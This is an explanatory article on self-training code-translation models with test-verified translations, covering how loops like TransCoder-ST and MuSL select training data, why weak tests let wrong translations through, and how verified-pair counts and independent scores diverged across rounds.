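# Iterative self-training of code-translation models on verified translations

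## How a round of self-training on verified translations works

Code translation means rewriting a program in another programming language so that it behaves the same. A translation model can learn to do this partly from its own output. It translates many programs, and the translations that pass automated tests become training data for the next version of the model. Researchers call this self-training, and each cycle is a round.

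Much of the demand for code translation comes from old code. *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues, 2020) cites the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which spent around $750 million and five years moving its platform from COBOL to Java. Security is a newer motive. Rust is designed to prevent the memory errors behind many security holes in C, and *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) counts 34 systems that use language models to translate C into Rust. Others translate C into CUDA, the language for programming Nvidia's graphics chips, to make programs run faster.

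Models that translate human languages learn from texts that exist in both languages, but programs seldom come in such pairs. Even unpaired code is scarce for CUDA. In *Mutual-Supervised Learning for Sequential-to-Parallel Code Translation*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that 26,000 GitHub repositories contain it, against 41 million for C. Paired programs also rarely come with tests that run in both languages, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bootstrapping Code Translation with Weighted Multilanguage Exploration*. Self-training makes up for this shortage by having the model write the missing half of each pair, so the method depends on how well the check rejects incorrect translations.

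### What counts as a correct translation

Ke and colleagues define the goal as functional equivalence. A program x and its translation y are equivalent if x(t) = y(t) for every valid input t. The definition is limited to valid inputs because a function that takes an array and its length, for example, need not return a sensible answer when the length doesn't match the array.

No procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. This follows from Rice's theorem of 1953. For any program P, a function that runs P and then returns 0 is equivalent to one that returns 0 immediately exactly when P finishes. A checker that was right about every pair could therefore decide whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Some pairs can still be proved equivalent, and a few training loops rely on such proofs. Most rely on tests, which run both programs on some inputs and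 compare the results.

Translation has one advantage over writing code from a description: running the original program gives the correct outputs. The test inputs still have to come from somewhere, and old code often has none. Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* describes a 40,000-line Fortran simulator with no test suite. Self-training loops therefore need a tester, which is whatever supplies the inputs: a search tool, a language model or a fixed suite.

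A function of two 32-bit integers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a test suite may include five or ten of them. In one example from Hassnain, a C function returns the hexagonal number n(2n − 1), but its Rust translation returns n². The two agree only at 0 and 1; for n = 3 they give 15 and 9. VERT, the system that made the translation, recorded it as passing both of its checks, but the checks as released never compared the two programs on an input that exposes the difference. Across eleven systems, Hassnain found 86 defective translations that the systems' own checks had accepted, and 81 of them were accepted because the checks never compared the programs on an input that exposes the defect.

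Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how many faulty rewrites ordinary test suites miss. They had six language models rewrite Python programs to be simpler or faster, then ran each original and its rewrite on 1,000 to 2,000 generated inputs. Of the 933 rewrites that changed the program's behaviour, 202 (22%) had passed the existing tests. The benchmark with 21 tests per problem did no better than the one with fewer than eight, missing 22% of the faulty rewrites compared with 21%. The study only covered rewrites within Python, but a translation loop uses the same kind of check.

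### Back-translation and the single wrong token

TransCoder, built by Lachaux and colleagues at Facebook AI Research, learned only from unpaired code. They first trained the model to fill in hidden tokens (the words and symbols that make up a program) in C++, Java and Python, and to restore functions they had scrambled. It learned to translate mainly through back-translation, a method borrowed from work on human languages. For example, the current model translates a real C++ function from GitHub into Python, probably with mistakes, and is then trained to produce the original C++ from that Python. The target is always existing code, so only the input is noisy. As the model gets better at one direction, it makes cleaner inputs for training the other.

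A noisy input does limited harm in English because a sentence with a wrong preposition usually keeps its meaning, but a program with one wrong symbol may not compile or may compute something else. In *Leveraging Automated Unit Tests for Unsupervised Code Translation*, Rozière, Zhang and colleagues (2021) show TransCoder translating a Python test for odd numbers into the Java line `return x & 1 == 1`. Without parentheses, this line does not compile because Java evaluates `==` before `&`, whereas Python evaluates `&` first.

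Division causes errors that are harder to notice. Lachaux and colleagues give the example of a C++ function, `compute_average`, that returns `(a + b) / 2` for two integers and drops any remainder. TransCoder's first choice in Python used the same expression, but Python's `/` keeps the fraction, so the average of 3 and 4 comes out as 3.5 instead of 3. Back-translation cannot catch this error. It would train the model to match Python's `/` with C++'s `/`, which would reinforce the mistake.

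But the model did produce the correct version, `(a + b) // 2`, with beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and returns a ranked list. From Java to Python, TransCoder's single best guess was right for 35.0% of functions, while a list of 25 candidates contained at least one right answer for 68.7%. The model could often generate a correct translation but had no way to identify it among the candidates.

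### The loop

Candidate translations can be checked by running them. Rozière and colleagues built a self-training loop on this idea and called the result TransCoder-ST, for "self-trained". They generated tests with EvoSuite, a tool that evolves test inputs for Java functions. They kept only test suites that caught more than 90% of deliberately planted faults (a measure known as the mutation score), and used simple scripts to translate the tests into Python and C++.

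1. The current model writes several candidate translations of each source program. TransCoder-ST wrote 20, by beam search.
2. Each candidate runs on the test inputs, and the computer compares its results with those of the original. A candidate that fails to compile or crashes has failed.
3. The first candidate on the list that passes every test joins the training set, paired with its original. A source program with no passing candidate contributes nothing this round.
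4. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce one half of each pair when given the other half.
5. The improved model goes back to step 1 and translates the source programs again. The rounds stop when the score on a separate validation set no longer improves.

Suppose the source is a Java version of the averaging function. Java, like C++, drops the fractional part when it divides integers, so the tester has recorded that the inputs 4 and 6 give 5, and that 3 and 4 give 3. The model's most likely candidate is `(a + b) / 2`. It passes the first test because it returns 5.0, which Python treats as equal to 5, but it fails the second because it returns 3.5. The next candidate, `(a + b) // 2`, passes both tests, and the loop stores it with the Java original. Fine-tuning then makes the model more likely to use `//` wherever Java divides integers. In the next round, another function that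 repeatedly halves a counter, and for which all 20 candidates had used `/`, may get a passing translation and enter the training set for the first time.

The same process can also add wrong translations to the training data. Java's integer division rounds towards zero, whereas Python's `//` rounds down. For the inputs −3 and 0, the Java function returns −1 and the stored Python returns −2. Neither test had a negative sum, so the check produced a false accept, meaning a wrong translation that passed. A single test with a negative odd sum would have caught the error. Fine-tuning on this translation teaches the model to repeat the error as readily as it would teach a correct pattern.

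Loops differ in which half of a pair the model learns to write. Rozière and colleagues train in both directions, so the model also learns to reproduce its own earlier translations. They also pair the Python and C++ translations of the same Java function, so both halves are model output. Ke and colleagues train the model only in the back-translation direction, with the verified translation as input and the original program as target. They also train the tester. Wu and colleagues use reinforcement learning, with the pass or fail result as the reward. Running code during training has become the usual practice. *Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation via Reinforcement Learning with Execution-Based Verifiable Supervision* (Yuki, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares ten training methods from 2020 to 2026, seven of which do this.

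### Scoring a translation model

Lachaux and colleagues also introduced the measure that much of this work still uses. Computational accuracy, or CA@1, is the share of source programs whose top translation passes all of the benchmark's tests. Their test set has 463 to 481 functions per target language, taken from the programming site GeeksforGeeks, with ten inputs for each. With one guess per function, TransCoder scored from 24.7% (Python to Java) to 80.9% (Java to C++). Newer models score much higher on this set. Wu and colleagues measured an average of 88.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, before training it on translation.

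Pass@k is the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled translations passes all tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the formula now in general use. Draw n samples for a program, with n at least as large as k, and count the c samples that pass. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all programs, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong.

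With n = 10 and c = 3, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. For k = 5, 21 of the 252 ways to pick five samples contain only wrong ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. If a second program has no passing sample, it scores 0 on both, and the averages fall to 0.15 and 0.46. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ gives 0.83 for the first program, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. A round of self-training can raise pass@1 just by making the model more likely to produce a correct translation it could already produce, while a rise in pass@k at large k suggests that the model now solves programs it used to miss.

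Older studies scored translations by their similarity to a reference, most often with BLEU, which counts the runs of tokens that two texts share. A Python translation that confuses `/` with `//` when computing an average would score almost perfectly, while a correct translation that uses a different loop or different names would score badly. From C++ to Java, only 3.1% of TransCoder's translations matched the reference exactly, but 60.9% passed the tests.

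Lachaux and colleagues concluded that BLEU correlates poorly with correctness, although the six language directions in their own results rank in the same order on both measures. Chen and colleagues provide better evidence. They plotted the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem and found that the two groups overlapped heavily. BLEU can also rank models incorrectly. In the C-to-CUDA tests of Ke and colleagues, the specialised model CodeRosetta scored higher than the general model DeepSeek-R1 on BLEU (83.4 to 71.4) but lower on pass@1 (76.0% to 82.2%).

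### Three numbers that can rise

A multi-round experiment can show progress in three figures, and they need not move together.

The simplest measure of progress is the number of translations kept. It counts the source programs for which at least one candidate passed, so when the loop draws 20 candidates per program, it is roughly like pass@20 on the training programs. The count goes up when the model improves, but also when the tests get easier, the pool of sources grows, or the model settles into forms that happen to pass the tests.

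The score on the training tester is the share of translations that pass tests from the same source as those used in the loop, ideally on programs that the model never trained on. Holding programs back guards against memorised answers, but it doesn't help catch errors that the tests miss. If the tests never include a negative odd sum, the faulty `//` passes in both training and evaluation.

Only independent tests, with inputs from a different source, can expose that fault, and only if those inputs include a case that triggers it. For a model trained on translations verified with EvoSuite tests, CA@1 on the GeeksforGeeks functions is the independent test score.

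Drift is a change in the model's output across rounds that the check either does not penalise or actively favours. When drift occurs, the number of translations kept and the score on the training tester keep rising while the independent score stalls or drops. In the fourth round of TransCoder-ST, average CA@1 fell while the number of kept pairs was still growing.

The two sets of tests differ in difficulty from the start, so the useful signal is whether the gap between their scores widens. Small changes mean little, because a score near 60% on 466 functions has a standard error of about two percentage points. The gap also doesn't show which tests are at fault. A translation may fail the independent tests because it is wrong, or because it faithfully copies what the original does on inputs the programmer never considered, such as numbers too large for the integer type. Distinguishing these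 cases requires inspecting the translations.

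## How translations are selected for training

The source of the test inputs strongly affects which translations enter the training data. Existing self-training loops take these inputs from a search tool, a language model, or Python tests converted into other languages by fixed rules.

### Searching for inputs

Rozière and colleagues used EvoSuite, a search tool that evolves test inputs for Java functions. It runs a set of inputs through a function and scores them with a fitness function, which gives higher scores to inputs that reach more of the code or expose more planted faults. It then recombines the best inputs, changes some of them at random and scores the new generation. The search stops when the scores level off or when it reaches the time limit, which Rozière and colleagues set at 20 seconds per function. The finished tests pair each input with the original function's result.

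This kind of search turns up inputs that few programmers would try. For a function that computes integer powers, one EvoSuite test raises −13,133 to the power 2,743 and expects −1,787,379,173. The true answer has more than 11,000 digits, but Java keeps only the last 32 bits. A Python translation that uses ordinary Python integers, which have no size limit, fails this test. Rozière and colleagues capped integer inputs at about 46,000 so that the product of any two fits in 32 bits, but the cap doesn't help when a function multiplies repeatedly.

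### What a mutation score measures

Some EvoSuite test suites barely test the function, so Rozière and colleagues filtered the suites by mutation score. A mutant is a copy of the original program with one small deliberate fault, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. A test suite kills a mutant if at least one test gives a different result on the mutant than on the original. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills.

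One of their examples is a function that forces a number `a` into the range from `min` to `max`:

`a < min ? min : (a > max ? max : a)`

The function returns `min` if `a` is less than `min`, `max` if `a` is greater than `max`, and `a` otherwise. The table shows the results of running four tests on four mutants of this function. The first test and the first mutant come from Rozière and colleagues, and the others are added here to complete the example. A result in bold differs from the original function's result, which means that the test kills the mutant.

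| Test (a, min, max) | Original | `<` becomes `>` | `>` becomes `<` | Returns `max` for `min` | Returns `min` for `max` | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −800, −800, −1 | −800 | −800 | **−1** | −800 | −800 | 0.25 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 5 | **0** | **10** | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| −3, 0, 10 | 0 | **−3** | 0 | **10** | 0 | 0.75 |
| 15, 0, 10 | 10 | **0** | **15** | 10 | **0** | 1.00 |

A test suite must kill at least 19 of a function's 20 mutants to score above the 0.9 threshold. Requiring a perfect score would throw out good suites, because some mutants behave exactly like the original. For example, changing `a < min` to `a <= min` affects the comparison only when the two numbers are equal, and the function returns the same value either way.

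About 40% of the suites passed the threshold, and many of the rest scored 0. Rozière and colleagues also required at least two assertions (checks on a result), because high-scoring suites with only one usually tested trivial functions, such as one that returns a constant. They preferred mutation scores to code coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, because a suite with no assertions can cover every line without detecting any errors.

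### Tests from a language model

In their method, MuSL (mutual-supervised learning), Ke and colleagues used a language model as the tester instead of EvoSuite, which they considered very slow and hard to adapt to new languages. The conference version, *QiMeng-MuPa* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), renames the method. The tester reads a function and writes five tests at once, which is meant to make them more varied. The tests contain only inputs, since running the original function gives the expected results.

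Ke and colleagues count a set of tests as valid if all five run, whether or not the tests would expose a wrong translation. In one of their examples, a C function goes through a list of objects detected in an image. If an object's index is 0, the function fills the output with −1, and otherwise it copies the object's box, score and label. Four of the five tests supply a single object with index 0, so they never reach the copying code. The fifth supplies eight objects but only eight of the 32 box coordinates they need. C doesn't check array bounds, so a test like this may still run, using whatever lies next in memory.

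### Carrying Python tests to other languages

Language models write better tests for Python than for languages that are rare in their training data. Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs*, therefore had a model write tests for Python functions. They ran the tests on the original code, dropped the faulty tests, and removed functions whose tests covered too little code, which left 133,168 functions. They then converted the tests to Julia, Lua, OCaml, R and Racket with MultiPL-E, a rule-based tool, and used them to check translations into those languages.

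Rules are enough because most such tests call the function on plain data and compare the result with other plain data. Wu and colleagues give the example of a function that lists cubes. The Python test `assert cubes_dict(2) == {1: 1, 2: 8}` becomes a C++ test that compares the result with `std::map<long,long>({{1, 1}, {2, 8}})`, and a Java test that uses a `HashMap` with the same contents. Only 0.2% of their tests failed to convert.

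Yuki and colleagues argue that a test converted by rules is exactly as trustworthy as the Python original, whereas a model that rewrites tests can introduce errors. They restricted their tests to assertions about literal values and kept only programs with at least five tests that ran correctly on the original. The average program had 11.4 tests.

A Python test converted faithfully to another language checks only the inputs that seemed useful for Python. Python integers never overflow, so a test writer has little reason to try very large ones. If a C++ translation stores a running total in a 32-bit integer, the converted tests will catch the overflow only if one of them produces a total too large for that type.

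### What a failed check shows

When researchers run the tests on the original program first, a later failure usually means the translation is wrong, but errors in converting the tests can also cause failures. Rozière and colleagues found that about 5.6% of EvoSuite's tests didn't convert properly because they expected the function to throw an exception. No translation could pass those tests, so the functions they covered contributed nothing to training. Among test suites with high mutation scores, the figure was below 2%.

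MuSL checks the tests and the translation together. It runs the original and the translation on the five inputs and keeps the pair, along with its tests, only if every result matches. Ke and colleagues take a match as a sign that the tests are valid and the translation is equivalent. A match is weaker evidence than they suggest, because if all five tests miss the copying code in the image example, the results will match whether or not the translation copies correctly.

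If the results differ or something crashes, the check doesn't show whether the translation or the test is wrong. For CUDA, the error could also be in the extra code that reserves memory on the graphics chip and moves data there and back, which a language model also writes. Running the tests on the original alone would settle some cases, since a test that doesn't compile there is broken. MuSL instead discards every failed pair, including correct translations whose tests were broken. If 60% of translations were correct, half of the test sets were valid, and the two were unrelated, only about 30% of functions would yield a correct pair.

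Whether some translations fail depends on which inputs count as valid. Ke and colleagues describe a C function that computes (x / (x − 2.3))³ for each number x. One test used the input 2.3. Because the function stores x less precisely than the constant 2.3, the difference is a tiny number instead of zero, and the C program returns about −10²³. A CUDA translation by OpenAI's o1 model returned infinity and failed the test. The outputs differ, but few users of the function would care which one they got.

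### Choosing among passing candidates

Often several candidates for the same program pass. Rozière and colleagues kept the passing translation that the model ranked highest among 20 candidates. Wu and colleagues drew eight samples for each target language and kept one passing sample at random to reuse as a source program later in training.

The choice among passing translations matters when the tests miss an error. In the earlier averaging example, the Python translation `(a + b) // 2` passes the tests but rounds negative averages the wrong way. If `int((a + b) / 2)`, which rounds them correctly, also passes but ranks lower, keeping the first passing candidate selects the faulty version every time, and the model learns the same mistake from every averaging function in the collection. A random choice sometimes selects the correct version, although it still favors forms that the model samples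 more often. Neither rule compares the passing candidates with each other. Running both on −3 and 0 would have shown that they disagree, so at least one had to be wrong.

### How many of the kept translations are correct

A simple calculation shows how the purity of the kept data, meaning the share that is correct, depends on the difficulty of the programs. Suppose that a fraction p of the candidates for a program are correct, and that the tests accept all of these plus a fraction f of the wrong ones. Then

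purity = p / (p + (1 − p)f).

In a hypothetical example, one wrong translation in ten passes the tests (f = 0.1). If the model translates a program correctly half the time, purity is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 0.91. For a hard program with p = 0.05, purity is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095), or 0.34, so about two wrong translations pass the same tests for every correct one. To reach a purity of 0.9 on the hard programs, f would have to fall to about 0.006.

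Generating more candidates per program lowers the share of correct translations in the training set as a whole. With equal numbers of the easy and hard programs and one candidate each, 55% of the easy programs and 14.5% of the hard ones enter the training set, and 79% of the kept translations are correct. With 20 candidates each, nearly all the easy programs and 96% of the hard ones enter, and the correct share drops to 63%. The share of correct translations within each kind of program stays the same, but the hard programs, whose kept translations are less often correct, now make up almost half of the data. These figures assume that candidates fail independently. In practice, one model's candidates tend to share mistakes, so fewer hard programs would enter.

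A mutation score threshold of 0.9 does not guarantee that f stays below 0.1, because the mutation score describes small mechanical changes to the original program, while f describes the mistakes that a translation model makes. The averaging function shows how much the two can differ. Its two tests check that 4 and 6 give 5, and that 3 and 4 give 3. Together they kill every mutant that swaps an arithmetic operator, a variable or a constant, or that adds 1 to a value, subtracts 1 or negates it, so the suite scores 1.0 on these mutants. Yet it accepts the faulty `//` translation every time, because the fault comes from a difference between Java and Python that no change to the Java program reproduces.

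The difference can also go the other way, because many wrong translations fail to compile or call a function that doesn't exist, and even a poor test suite rejects those. Dristi and Dwyer found that 22% of faulty rewrites had passed existing tests. This is a more direct estimate of f, though it comes from rewrites within Python. At that rate, purity would be 0.82 for the easy programs and 0.19 for the hard ones.

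### Model-written inputs and model-written targets

The harm done by a false accept also depends on which half of the pair the model learns to write. In MuSL, the target is always the original program, and for each kept pair training minimises

−Σ log p(xⱼ | x₁ … xⱼ₋₁, y),

where xⱼ is the j-th token of the original and y is the generated translation. In other words, the model learns to predict each token of the original from the tokens before it and from the generated program. To learn to translate C into CUDA, it therefore trains on real CUDA code paired with C that the model wrote.

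TransCoder-ST trains in six directions between Java, Python and C++, but every original function is in Java. Only the directions from Python to Java and from C++ to Java therefore have targets from real codebases. In the other four, the target is the model's own output. Training alternates evenly between directions, so about two-thirds of the batches teach the model to reproduce code that a model wrote. Between Python and C++, the model wrote both functions, so a mistake in either one makes the pair incorrect.

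A wrong translation can pass its tests by leaving out a branch that they never reach. If this translation is the training target, the model is trained to turn a full program into an incomplete one, and from repeated examples it could easily learn to drop rarely used branches. If the translation is the input instead, the model has to produce a branch that the input gives no hint of. It can't learn to guess the missing code reliably, though it may learn to add code that the source doesn't contain. Using real code as the target also keeps the model's output close to what programmers write. The drawback is that the model trains on model-written inputs, while its users will give it code written by people.

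Real code can serve as the training target only where enough of it exists. The Stack, a large public collection of code, has 64 GB of Python but only about 1 GB of OCaml. To make models better at writing OCaml, Cassano and colleagues trained them on OCaml that a model had translated from Python. The task was to write programs from descriptions, so the translations served as targets, and the tests were the main protection against learning from wrong translations.

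### Which programs are left

Before any model translates anything, the need to run code has already removed many programs. The table shows how many survived this preparation.

| Study | Starting collection | Left | Share left | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rozière and colleagues | 333,542 Java functions | 103,488 | 31% | A test suite with a mutation score above 0.9 and at least two assertions |
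| Ke and colleagues | 501,732 C functions | 14,687 | 3% | Compiles on its own |
| Ke and colleagues | 129,497 CUDA functions | 28,756 | 22% | Compiles on its own |
| Wu and colleagues | About 10,000 Python programs | 5,584 | 56% | A valid function signature, convertible tests and no overlap with the benchmarks |

The Java figure understates the loss because the 333,542 functions included only those that compile in isolation. That requirement excludes most functions that call outside libraries or other functions in the same project. Rozière and colleagues also kept only functions whose inputs and outputs were numbers, strings, true-or-false values, or arrays and lists of these, because their scripts couldn't convert tests for other types. This excludes most code that works on a program's own objects. Yuki and colleagues similarly required each Python program to be a single function with no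 classes and only standard-library imports.

The translations that pass selection are mostly short, self-contained calculations. The C functions that Ke and colleagues used for evaluation come from the same collection as their training data, had to pass a similar compilation filter, and average fewer than seven lines. The code that companies most want to translate is often very different. A bank's old COBOL system, for example, spends much of its time reading files and updating records, and its parts depend on one another.

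The filter can also change the balance between languages. Ke and colleagues began with almost four times as many C functions as CUDA functions and ended with about half as many. Since MuSL always uses the original code as the target, the model trains on more examples of writing CUDA than of writing C.

After this preparation, a program still needs a translation that passes. Yuki and colleagues started with 11,124 tested Python programs, and the rules could convert the tests for 11,070 of them to JavaScript and for 10,011 to Ada, a language used mainly in aviation and defence. A language model then produced a passing translation for 91.3% of the JavaScript programs but only 15.9% of the Ada ones. The main limit for Ada was the model's ability rather than the availability of tests, so the language in which the model most needed practice supplied the fewest verified programs.

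## The TransCoder-ST experiment with a fixed test generator

Rozière and colleagues ran their loop for four rounds and published the model's score on independent tests for each. The number of verified translations rose in every round. The score rose in the first three rounds, but in the fourth it fell below its first-round level.

The study dates from 2021 and appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2022. The reversal is easier to interpret than most because the loop translated the same collection of Java functions in every round and checked the results with the same kind of EvoSuite tests. The growing number of translations therefore came from changes in the model, not from easier tests or a larger pool of programs.

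### Models, training and test set

Rozière and colleagues started the loop with two existing models, TransCoder for Java to C++ and DOBF for Java to Python. DOBF is a related model that had also been trained to restore the original names in code after they were replaced with meaningless ones. Both models have six layers that process the source program and six that generate the translation. Their published dimensions imply roughly 250 million parameters each, which is very small by current standards.

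In the first round, these two models translated the 103,488 Java functions that had good enough tests. The verified pairs served as training data for all six directions between Java, Python and C++. For the next round, Rozière and colleagues picked the saved version of the new model that was best at Java to C++ and the one that was best at Java to Python, and used them to translate the Java functions again. All the new data came from those two directions, so getting better at another direction, such as Python to C++, did not directly improve the training data.

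The independent test came from Lachaux and colleagues, who had collected 852 functions from GeeksforGeeks for validation and testing. They chose functions whose Java, Python and C++ versions use similar algorithms and give the same results. The validation functions were used to choose which saved version of a model to use, and the published scores come from the test functions. Both sets come from GeeksforGeeks, so the selection already favoured models that do well on that site's problems, yet the score still fell in the fourth round.

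Rozière and colleagues write that they reload TransCoder and DOBF when fine-tuning, which suggests that every round restarted from the original models, but they don't say this explicitly for rounds two to four. If every round did restart, the fall must be due to the fourth round's data or to chance. If training continued from the third-round model, the additional training on similar pairs could also have caused it. Rozière and colleagues report one result per round, with no repeated runs or margins of error.

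### More pairs, then a lower score

The table shows how many verified pairs each round produced and the average CA@1 over the six directions. The scores come from beam search with ten candidates.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java and C++ pairs | 27,875 | 37,769 | 47,729 | 60,495 |
| Java and Python pairs | 33,496 | 43,194 | 43,956 | 45,311 |
| C++ and Python pairs | 14,935 | 21,026 | 27,080 | 32,869 |
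| All pairs | 76,306 | 101,989 | 118,765 | 138,675 |
| Average CA@1 | 61.1% | 61.6% | 63.1% | 59.4% |

Before self-training, the average was 53.7%, using the better of the two original models for each direction. The first round added 7.4 points, and the next two together added only 2.0. The fourth round lowered the average by almost 4 points, although it had 17% more training pairs than the third. Another version of the paper leaves out the first round and numbers the others one to three, so this drop appears there as round three.

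The training functions were much harder for the models than the test functions. When translating from Java to C++, TransCoder's first guess was right for 79.8% of the GeeksforGeeks test functions. Even with 20 guesses per function, it produced a passing C++ translation for only 27% of the GitHub functions in the training collection. By the fourth round, that share had risen to 58%. For Python, it rose from 32% to 44%.

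Part of this growth may come from memorization. Once a translation passes, it enters the training data, and the next model trains on it before translating the same Java function again. Functions that passed once are therefore likely to pass again, and the count can rise even if the model improves little on unfamiliar code. Scores on a separate set of Java functions with EvoSuite tests, kept out of training, would have distinguished memorization from skill, but Rozière and colleagues report none.

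### Which directions lost ground

The average hides large differences between the directions.

| Direction | Best earlier model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ to Java | 65.1% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 66.5% | 65.3% |
| C++ to Python | 47.1% | 56.2% | 58.3% | 56.2% | 48.2% |
| Java to C++ | 79.8% | 81.6% | 83.7% | 85.2% | 81.1% |
| Java to Python | 52.7% | 61.8% | 63.3% | 66.3% | 58.1% |
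| Python to C++ | 32.6% | 46.8% | 46.4% | 48.1% | 48.9% |
| Python to Java | 45.7% | 55.1% | 52.2% | 56.6% | 54.7% |

Most of the fall came from the two directions that translate into Python. Java to Python lost 8.2 points and C++ to Python lost 8.0, or 38 and 37 of the 463 test functions. C++ to Python ended only about one point above the original TransCoder, so the fourth round erased nearly all of the loop's earlier gain in that direction. Java to C++ lost about four points, and Python to C++ gained just under one.

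The amount of training data does not explain this pattern. Between the third and fourth rounds, the number of Java and Python pairs grew by only 3%, yet Java to Python had the largest fall. The number of Java and C++ pairs grew by 27%, and Java to C++ fell half as far. If the data caused these falls, the content of the new translations is a likelier reason than their number. Rozière and colleagues blame translations that pass the EvoSuite tests but conflict with the benchmark's tests, such as Python code that reproduces Java's integer overflow. This would most affect translation into Python.

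The eight-point fall is hard to attribute to the choice of test functions. The difference between two independent scores near 50% on 463 functions has a standard error of about 3.3 points, and the true uncertainty should be smaller because both rounds used the same functions. The fall is also nearly twice the largest change in any translation direction between earlier rounds, the 4.4 points that Python to Java gained in round three. However, the two large falls should not count as separate confirmations, because both involve translating largely the same functions into Python.

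Randomness in training is harder to rule out. Two training runs on the same data can produce different results, and without repeats the size of that variation is unknown. A second series of runs might have peaked in round two or round five. The overall gain from self-training is much more certain, since the models from each of the first three rounds beat the original models in every translation direction.

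This single series of runs shows that the number of verified translations and the independent score can move in opposite directions. It does not show how often this happens, and the models were so weak that the result may not hold for current ones. A stronger model would probably start with fewer mistakes like confusing `/` and `//`, and the same tests might affect its remaining errors differently. *Anchoring Self-Play for Code Repair* reports a similar result from a newer experiment on another task. A model practised on bugs it had written itself, with unit tests as the only check, and got better at fixing its own bugs but worse at fixing real ones.

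### Training while translating

Rozière and colleagues call the four-round procedure offline training because the model translates the whole collection before it trains. They also built an online version in which the model alternates between translating and training, so new translations always come from the latest model and nobody has to start each round by hand.

The online version keeps verified pairs in a store called a cache, and works as follows.

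1. Before training begins, the cache receives verified pairs from the offline method. In the code that Rozière and colleagues released, the original TransCoder and DOBF models write these first translations.
2. At each step, the program checks how full the cache is. If any pair of languages has fewer than 500 examples, the model has to write new translations. This is the warm-up rule, and it stops the model from training over and over on a handful of pairs.
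3. If the cache is full enough, the program chooses at random, with equal probability, between old and new examples. For old examples, it draws pairs from the cache and trains on them.
4. For new examples, the model writes 20 candidates for each of a batch of Java functions, and the tests select the ones to keep. The model trains on the new pairs once, and they go into the cache.
5. Each time the program draws a pair from the cache, it deletes that pair with probability 0.3.

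These settings determine how often the model sees each example. A pair in the cache has a 0.7 chance of surviving each draw, so the expected number of draws before it disappears is

1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.3.

Adding the pair's first use, when the model creates it, gives 4.3, which Rozière and colleagues round to about four. With a lower removal probability, the model would get more training out of each translation, which takes a lot of compute to produce because it requires generating 20 candidates and running the tests. But the model would also train more on translations from older, weaker versions of itself.

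The online version averaged 66.3%, 3.2 points above the best offline round and 12.6 above the original models. It beat every offline round in five of the six directions. The exception was Java to C++, where the third offline round scored 85.2% and the online version 84.6%. Python to C++ improved most, from 32.6% for TransCoder to 56.7%.

One weakness of the comparison is that the 66.3% probably comes from six versions of the model rather than one, since the released code has a separate best checkpoint, or saved version of the model, for each direction. Training stopped once Java to Python had gone 25 checks without improving on the validation functions. Rozière and colleagues give the scores of the best checkpoints but not the scores over the course of training. Scores might have fallen in a longer online run, as they did in the fourth offline round, and the published figures would not show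 it.

### Training without the cache

The idea of the cache comes from speech recognition. *SlimIPL* (Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues, 2020) trained a model on a small amount of audio with human transcripts and a much larger amount that the model transcribed itself. With only 10 hours of human transcripts, training collapsed when the model learned from fresh transcripts at every step, and the model began to produce empty transcripts. Training remained stable with a cache of older transcripts. With 100 hours of human transcripts, the model depended less on its own output and did about equally well with or without the cache.

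TransCoder-ST has no human translations, but it does have tests, which would reject an empty program. Even so, when trained without the cache, the model improved at first, then overfitted to a few examples it had generated, and its performance dropped after a few epochs (an epoch is a fixed amount of training between checks). Rozière and colleagues explain that the model can fit a few functions too closely and stop producing translations that pass the tests for the others. The next training examples are then even less varied, which makes the problem worse. All of these examples have passed their tests, but the tests check one translation at a time, so they cannot stop the training data from narrowing to a few programs.

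The best checkpoints from training without a cache averaged 59.4%, compared with 64.7% for the full method. Both figures use greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step. The fourth offline round also scored 59.4%, but with beam search, so the match is a coincidence. Because Rozière and colleagues selected checkpoints from before the collapse, the 5.3-point difference understates how badly the run ended. Removing the cache lowered the Java to C++ score only from 84.1% to 83.7%, but lowered the Python to C++ score from 52.2% to 41.2%.

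Most of this difference seems to come from starting with a filled cache. A model that started with an empty cache averaged 60.1%, barely above the model with no cache. Filling the cache in advance raised the average to 64.7%. An early supply of varied, verified pairs may matter because the model at first translates relatively few functions correctly. The cache probably also made training steadier, but the scores of selected checkpoints are a poor measure of steadiness.

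When the model generated only one translation per function during training, using greedy decoding, the average was 62.7%, two points below the full method. Training was much faster because the program had one candidate to run per function instead of 20. The initial cache still contained pairs that the original models had found with 20 candidates, so generating many candidates at the start did not fully make up for generating only one during training.

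### New solutions or a better order

Self-training could raise CA@1 just by moving correct translations already on the model's list to the top. Reordering the list cannot change CA@20, the share of functions for which at least one of the 20 candidates passes the benchmark's tests, so Rozière and colleagues measured it to find out whether self-training did more.

| Model | First candidate passes | Any of 20 passes |
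|---|---|---|
| Best earlier models | 53.4% | 70.5% |
| Offline, round 1 | 61.1% | 75.3% |
| Offline, round 2 | 61.4% | 75.8% |
| Offline, round 3 | 63.0% | 75.8% |
| Offline, round 4 | 59.2% | 73.6% |
| Online | 66.3% | 77.2% |

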